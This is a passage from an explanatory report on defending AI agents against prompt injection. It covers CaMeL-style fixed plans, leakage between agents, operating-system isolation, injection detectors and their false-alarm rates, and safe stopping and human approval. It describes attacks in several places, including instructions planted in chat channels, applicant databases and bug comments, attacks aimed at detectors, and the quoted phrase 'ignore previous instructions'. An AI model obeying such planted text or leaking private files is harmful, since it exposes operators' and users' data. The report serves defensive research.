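4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their restrictions.
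5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy allows or blocks the call.

Suppose someone in the channel has written an instruction to forward every message to an outside address. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no way to forward anything. The worst it can do is return the attacker's address as Bob's.

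The policy in the last step has to handle the false address. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient. It would block the message to the attacker, but also the one to the real Bob, because both addresses came from the channel. An operator would probably need a looser policy, such as asking the user to confirm the address.

### What the design guarantees

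*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. This means that the agent's choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as honest tool descriptions.

The planning model is no better than other models at telling who wrote its input, but none of that input comes from strangers. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as attackers make more attempts or train better attack programs.

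Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. If the plan contains "email the manager if the report mentions a delay", a forged report can trigger that email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering". The data that goes into each step has only as much protection as the policies give it.

For the calendar agent, a plan might fetch the issue, have the quarantined model choose a file and write a correction, run the tests, and submit a pull request. The stranger's comment can't add a step to this plan, but it might cause the quarantined model to name the billing settings as the file to open. If the tool for opening files accepts both repositories, the program will read the private file in a step that the plan allows. The labels can prevent the leak at the last step if the operator has written a policy against publishing data that only employees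 may read.

### When agents pass text to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team of agents can lose the guarantee even if every member runs CaMeL. They asked a team to send a summary of job applicants to someone on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. One agent read the database and passed the result to an orchestrator, which assigns the work. Neither agent's plan changed. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treats the orchestrator's requests as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

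The researchers also proved that in any team with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, if users can ask the agents to pass results along, some request will let that data affect another agent's plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that contains data from a tool. The variables carry that data with its labels attached.

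Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect by adapting AgentDojo to teams of agents and making 949 attacks on each model in each setup. They switched off all the policies, so the results show how well the fixed plans work alone.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
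| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, every successful attack used the route between agents. By the rule of three, zero successes in 949 attempts shows only that the success rate for similar attacks is probably below about 0.3%. Multi-CaMeL's design explains its zeros, which is a stronger reason to trust them. GPT-5.5's zero without CaMeL has no such explanation, and a better attacker might succeed.

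However, running CaMeL in each agent made the agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

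Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write instructions for handling data it hasn't seen. An undefended agent can work out a tool's output format from its reply. For CaMeL, the researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output in advance, which they consider a small one-time job.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time, so a plan may run for an hour before a policy blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running it. It converts the plan's code into a map of the paths that execution could take, labels where each value comes from, and uses existing verification software to check every path against rules.

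This allows rules about an entire run. One of their examples, for an agent that helps a security team, requires the agent to close every incident ticket it opens:

Always(ticket open ⇒ Eventually(ticket closed))

Another rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path, and the planning model tries to repair the plan before any tool runs. The map treats loops as though they could repeat any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan. Checks that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still have to wait until the program runs.

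### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

A fixed plan suits a request like Bob's message, where the user has effectively named every step, but many requests leave more open. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into three groups. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user types in. A "param-open" request gives the action but leaves some details for the agent to read, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An "action-open" request lets the text the agent reads determine the action, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address.

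With no defence, fixed attacks on agents running GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases and in 43.3% and 63.9% of cases in the other two groups. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group, even when an attacking program adapted to them.

Progent and DRIFT did this partly by preventing the agent from doing its work. Ma and colleagues note that for many action-open tasks, both permit only tools that read. An agent that can only read a to-do list can't carry out the tasks on it, whether planted or genuine.

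Fixing a bug falls somewhere between the last two groups. The developer names the goal, but the agent has to read the report to learn which files matter, and it may have to try another file if a test fails. A CaMeL plan could include a loop that tries several files, but not a tool whose usefulness only becomes clear halfway through. If the agent needs such a tool, either someone has to issue a new request or the planning model has to see the untrusted text, which ends the guarantee.

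### False information and wrong labels

CaMeL gives much less protection against the stranger who writes only that the crash began with version 3 of a date library. The quarantined model would extract "version 2" as the version to install, and the agent would install it if the plan included an installation step. The label shows that a stranger supplied the number, so a policy can require confirmation, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

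Labels can also be wrong. If an employee copies a stranger's comment into an internal document, a system that labels text by the account that saved it will treat the comment as the employee's. Tool output has a similar problem, because someone has to choose which tools CaMeL trusts. Ma and colleagues expect CaMeL and ROPE to resist any rewording of an attack, but only when their policies are correctly specified.

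A correct labelling scheme can still have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of these systems, describes how information can escape CaMeL's labels when a program skips a step. Suppose a plan writes "no customers affected" in a note, then changes the note if a private file lists any. If the file lists none, the program skips the change and the note gets no private label, yet anyone who reads it learns that the file lists no affected customers. A single leak like this is small, and most systems of this kind tolerate it. A stranger can't order the planning model to write such a program, so this is probably more a weakness in the proof than an easy attack.

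### Isolation around the agent

Operating systems have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. They keep each program's memory separate, and the kernel at their core checks every request to open a file or use the network. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the model as an untrusted user, the program around it as the kernel, and its tools as the requests the kernel must check.

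Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on a user's own computer and can add new skills. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. They also enforced their file access controls at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who broke into that code could bypass the controls. Pirch and colleagues conclude that known techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that some of the agents' abilities are "insecure by design".

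Ordinary isolation restricts which resources an agent can reach, but it often can't separate good uses of a resource from bad ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email will also permit an email containing stolen data. A sandbox could have prevented the calendar agent's leak by blocking the private repository altogether. But if the agent sometimes needs that repository, the sandbox can't limit access to legitimate uses.

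Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose an operating system for agents to fill this gap. It has three trust zones:

- The input world contains web pages, tool results, messages from other agents and even the user's instructions. The system trusts none of it by default.
- The agent core contains the model, its working context and its memory, and the system protects it.
- The output world contains tools, places where data can go, and tasks handed to other agents. The agent gets as few permissions there as possible, and the system keeps records for later review.

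Everything that crosses between zones has to pass a check that the agent can't skip. The system labels incoming text and runs it through several filters. The label stays with the text in the agent's memory because a planted instruction may cause harm much later. In Zou and colleagues' example, one agent reads a hostile comment and saves a summary of it, and another agent later trusts the summary and releases malicious code. The system also compares each outgoing action with the agent's permissions and watches what the tool actually does on the computer, in case it starts another program with wider access.

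The filters on incoming text only make a successful injection less likely, while the limits on permissions apply regardless of what the model has read. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis and a comparison with existing products, but list no attack experiments among their contributions.

Operators can get some of the benefit without a new operating system. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules that run before an agent acts. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. One rule requires the user to confirm a bank transfer when the recipient isn't a relative. The same language works for automated vehicles, with triggers such as the start of rain or a red light. In tests, hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and kept simulated vehicles within traffic law in every scenario. When OpenAI's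 o1 model wrote the rules, they prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios. A rule catches only what its condition covers, so a check for destructive commands wouldn't catch a pull request containing billing settings.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that finds text in a repository telling it to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent a weak defence here and recommends repository rules that block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but can't merge it. It could still waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change wouldn't reach the live product without another decision.

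The barrier is also software, so faults in its code can undermine a guarantee about its design. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. They explain that an agent can be unsafe even if every component is correct, for example if a harmless skill's setup code runs before the permission check. They wrote specialised rules for two code-scanning programs and tested them on 217 advisories they had set aside. The better scanner found 75.1% of the flaws, up from 13.8% with its standard rules, but still missed about a quarter.

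### Training models to rank instructions

When AI developers train models to weigh text by its source, they typically rank the operator first, then the user, then anything a tool returns. One method shows the model an input with a planted instruction and two possible replies, and trains the model to prefer the reply that ignores the planted instruction.

This training leaves the agent free to read, change its plan and use any tool, so it avoids CaMeL's main drawback. It probably explains some of the progress on fixed attacks, such as the drop from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. But it only makes the agent less likely to obey hostile text. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that defences of this type generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

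Ranking also works best when instructions conflict. The stranger's comment offered advice on how to fix the crash, which didn't contradict the developer's request to fix it, so an agent that ranks the developer first could still follow that advice. Training is still worthwhile in a stricter design, because a quarantined model that resists planted text is less likely to return the attacker's address as Bob's.

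### The cost in finished work

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five fairly small or fast models and measured how many ordinary tasks the agents still completed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. DRIFT lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered completion rates by at most seven percentage points.

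ROPE tracks where data came from, as CaMeL does, and allows a sensitive detail such as a payment recipient only if it traces back to the user. ROPE's smaller loss suggests that most of CaMeL's loss comes from planning everything in advance rather than from the origin labels. DRIFT offered a worse trade-off. It relies partly on a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and the adaptive attacker more than doubled the attack success rate against it on each of the three main models, for example from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini.

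OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may lead people to use less governed tools. A developer whose protected agent fails on every fifth bug may paste the issue into an unprotected one that has the same access token. The calendar company might do better to run routine jobs, such as updating a version number, under a fixed plan. It could give harder bugs to a more flexible agent that can't open the private repository, and have the developer check its code before release.

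## Detecting that an agent has left its domain, and stopping it safely

The calendar agent's domain sheet ends with instructions for when the agent is outside its conditions: publish nothing, save the work privately and alert the developer. These instructions help only if something detects that the conditions no longer hold, and if stopping does less harm than carrying on. Automated cars meet both requirements fairly well in fog, but both are harder to meet for an agent that reads hostile text.

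### How a vehicle notices its limits

SAE International expects a Level 3 or 4 feature to detect that it is about to leave its domain while there is still time to act. A Level 3 feature then prompts the user to take over, while a Level 4 feature can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that ends the trip safely.

Engineers first turn each condition into something a sensor can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses the example of a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure fog by visibility, in five bands from over 1,610 metres down to under 60, and light in lux. Limits can depend on each other. One rule, which a program learned from simulated drives, puts the car inside its domain at 40 km/h but outside it at 50 km/h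 in the same light and fog.

During a drive, the current readings go into a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of linked events. The network estimates how likely the car's object detection is to work and how uncertain that estimate is. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), such monitoring can trigger reduced operation before normal driving becomes unsafe. The car can also detect worn lane lines, because its camera software stops finding lines where they should be.

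Monitoring works because whatever weakens the sensors usually shows up in their readings. Fog that hides a pedestrian also blurs the kerb. Setting the visibility limit at 60 metres also doesn't make fog settle at 61, but an attacker might deliberately stay just within a monitor's limit, as the researchers who used false GPS signals did.

### What an injection detector does

An agent's nearest equivalent to a fog sensor is a detector for injected text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The detector takes one piece of text and returns a yes or no, or a score that counts as "yes" above a chosen threshold. The system blocks text marked "yes" and passes the rest to the model. The detector keeps no record of earlier text and doesn't see what the model does next.

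Some detectors are small classifiers trained on examples, while others are general-purpose models instructed to look for injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites. On the pages' HTML, the researchers' own small detector caught about 98% of injections and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model with the best overall score, wrongly flagged about 14%. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% but missed about a fifth of the injections.

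A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate check can therefore add some protection even if the same model performs it.

Unlike a fog sensor, a detector built on a language model has to read the attacker's text, which can influence its decision. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes attacks addressed to the detector. In one, the attacker tells it to answer "No" for efficiency. In another, the attacker redefines prompt injection so that only deleting a database counts.

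### When the attacker adapts

Chen and colleagues used their detector to screen pages before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read them. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page and continued. An attacking program had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and revised the injection after each failure.

| Result | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
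| Original injections that succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Tasks hijacked within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Tasks hijacked within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but it mostly just delayed the adaptive attacker, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. Changing the model would have helped more, since the attacker succeeded on only 30.66% of the same tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 with no detector.

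*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed test typically isn't measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The defences that keep working against such attackers tend to rely on something the attacker can't easily change, such as provenance.

Attackers are also likely to improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from teams of AI agents that share notes and a ranking of their best attempts. Every model tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The tests were run with safeguards outside the models switched off, so the results don't measure detectors. However, the attacks would probably be hard to detect, because each asks for an action that is unrelated to the user's task but need not be harmful. In one, an agent booking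 a tutoring session ends up logging someone's vital signs, which a detector that looks for malicious requests might not flag.

### Why most alarms are false

Even if attackers never adapted, detectors would have a problem because hostile text is rare. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For 100,000 documents, the results would be:

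| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if r is the share of documents that are hostile, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones it flags, then

P(hostile | alarm) = r t / (r t + (1 − r) f)

For half the alarms to be real in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

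A detector's alarms can be right far more often in tests than in ordinary reading, because tests contain far more hostile text. Half of the test pages in *BrowseSafe++* contain an injection, so nearly 99% of the small detector's alarms on HTML are real. If only 1 page in 1,000 were hostile and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% of its alarms would be real.

Chen and colleagues' data collection provides a rough check from actual use. They started with about 603,000 pages that a deployed browser agent's classifier had flagged and added others that contained suspicious phrases. After they removed duplicates, a vote among three models confirmed an injection in only 5.3% of the pages.

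An attacker can also change r. In a thread where 1 comment in 10 is hostile, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real, but the company can't know in advance which threads those are.

False alarms also add up over a job. If an agent reads 50 harmless documents and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would cut short more than a third of such jobs.

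False alarms would probably affect reports of security bugs most. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an excellent score on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related subjects. They deliberately chose difficult texts, so the rate doesn't predict false alarms in normal use. But bug trackers tend to receive this kind of text. For example, an honest report that the calendar app runs any command typed into an event title has to include such a command.

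### Checks that don't depend on the text

The domain sheet allows the calendar agent to read strangers' comments, so a hostile comment doesn't by itself take the agent outside its domain. A new model version or a change in who can post does take it outside. A program can look up both of these, so they are easier to check than fog is for an automated car.

An attempt to break one of the sheet's rules is also a useful warning. If a job that has read a public comment tries to open the private repository, the program blocks the attempt and can alert the developer. Some alerts will be false, because a genuine bug may involve both repositories. But an attacker can't hide the attempt by rewording the comment, because the agent has to open the billing settings before it can leak them.

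Hsu and colleagues want the agent itself to recognise requests outside its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. In their example, a market research agent should refuse to act on margin calls, which are demands that an investor provide more collateral. This is a sensible extra check, but an attacker who has redirected the model may also have disabled that check.

### What a safe stop would require

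Under J3016, deciding how to stop a car can involve weighing the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. SAE International also describes a "failure mitigation strategy" for cases where the driving system can't perform the fallback or its user doesn't respond. The vehicle, not the driving system, then brings itself to a controlled stop, perhaps in its lane.

A hijacked agent needs a similar arrangement. A model that is following a stranger's instructions can't be relied on to stop in an orderly way, so the program around it has to stop it.

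Hsu and colleagues require a "defined and tested safe state" for agents that act without approval. The evidence for this state covers halting dangerous actions, limiting damage, preserving important data and reversing changes. They also grade actions by how easily someone can undo them. A draft is fully reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a payment is irreversible.

No single response is enough if an alarm goes off just after the original calendar agent, which lacks the sheet's limits, has published the billing settings.

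| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The model takes no new actions | The file is public, the access token works, and the comment is still in the model's input |
| Withdraw the access token | Nobody can use that token again | The file is public, and the agent can no longer remove it |
| Remove the published file | New visitors can't read it | People may have copied it |
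| Replace any passwords in the file | The old passwords stop working | Other private details are still exposed |
| Restart with clean input | The comment no longer affects the model | The bug may still need fixing |

A paused agent may therefore be less safe than a car parked on the shoulder. Strangers can still read the file while the agent is paused. Resuming the agent is also risky, because the model would continue from an input that contains the hostile comment.

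The company should probably withdraw the token first, then remove the file through an account the agent can't use. It should also practise the procedure, since people make mistakes under pressure, as when Cline deleted the wrong key. Automatically reversing the agent's latest changes after every alarm would be dangerous, because a stranger could trigger an alarm to remove a security fix.

The sheet's limits make stopping much simpler. Since the agent publishes only after the developer has seen every changed file, most of its unfinished work is a private draft that the company can discard. Pausing then comes close to a minimal risk condition. Access tokens that expire quickly would also help, because they stop working even if nobody notices the attack.

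### Stops that the attacker wants

Some attackers want the agent to stop, just as protesters use traffic cones to stop robotaxis. About a third of the attack pages that Chen and colleagues collected (12,995 of 38,675) were meant to disrupt the agent's task. In their test with the detector, 862 attacks succeeded, 14 of them even though the detector had blocked the page. Some of those 14 were meant to disrupt the task, so the block itself may have helped the attacker.

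Most of that attacking program's many goals required getting past the detector, but someone who only wants to stop the agent can try to set the detector off. A stranger could post "ignore previous instructions" under a bug report, and if every alarm stopped the job, the agent couldn't fix that bug until a person stepped in. Criminals exploiting a security hole in the calendar app could delay the fix by posting this under the report that describes the hole, and a better detector would make that easier.

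The program could instead remove the flagged comment and continue with the rest of the thread. This would sometimes discard steps the agent needs, just as a car can wrongly ignore a genuine sign. If the detector flags the original bug report, there may be nothing left to work on, and a person has to take the bug. The company can at least keep an alarm in one thread from stopping work on the others. An attacker would then need a new comment for each bug, which still takes little effort.

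People also pay less attention to alarms that go off repeatedly. An attacker could post dozens of crude injections to get the developer used to dismissing warnings, then post a careful one.

### What the person deciding has to see

When a Level 3 car requests a takeover at a crash scene, the user can look through the windscreen. A developer who gets a request from an agent sees only what the program displays, some of which an attacker may have written. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that testers attack this step by forging provenance labels where they can and by manipulating the person who approves requests.

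The request should therefore rest on facts that the program has recorded itself. Hsu and colleagues say that a person who approves each important action should see the specific resource it will affect. For the billing settings, the developer would need to see:

- the original request to fix the crash, in the developer's own words
- the exact action, including the fact that one file comes from the private repository
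- who will be able to read the result, which is everyone
- which outside accounts wrote text that the job has read
- the rule or alarm that caused the request

The model's explanation doesn't belong in this list, because the model wrote it after reading the stranger's comment. If the screen includes the explanation, it should appear separately, with a warning about its source. The program should also check each account against the company's own list of employees, because a stranger could name an account "billing-team".

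The developer also has to read the changed files, which an attacker may have influenced. The program can't hide these files, because the developer is being asked to publish them. It can show where each file came from, but the developer still has to judge whether the contents make sense.

A well-designed approval screen won't help if people approve everything. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting a proposal that is wrong but harmless, intercepting it before it takes effect, and recording how often reviewers catch it. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the deployment is reclassified into a higher autonomy tier, even if its settings still require approval for every important action.
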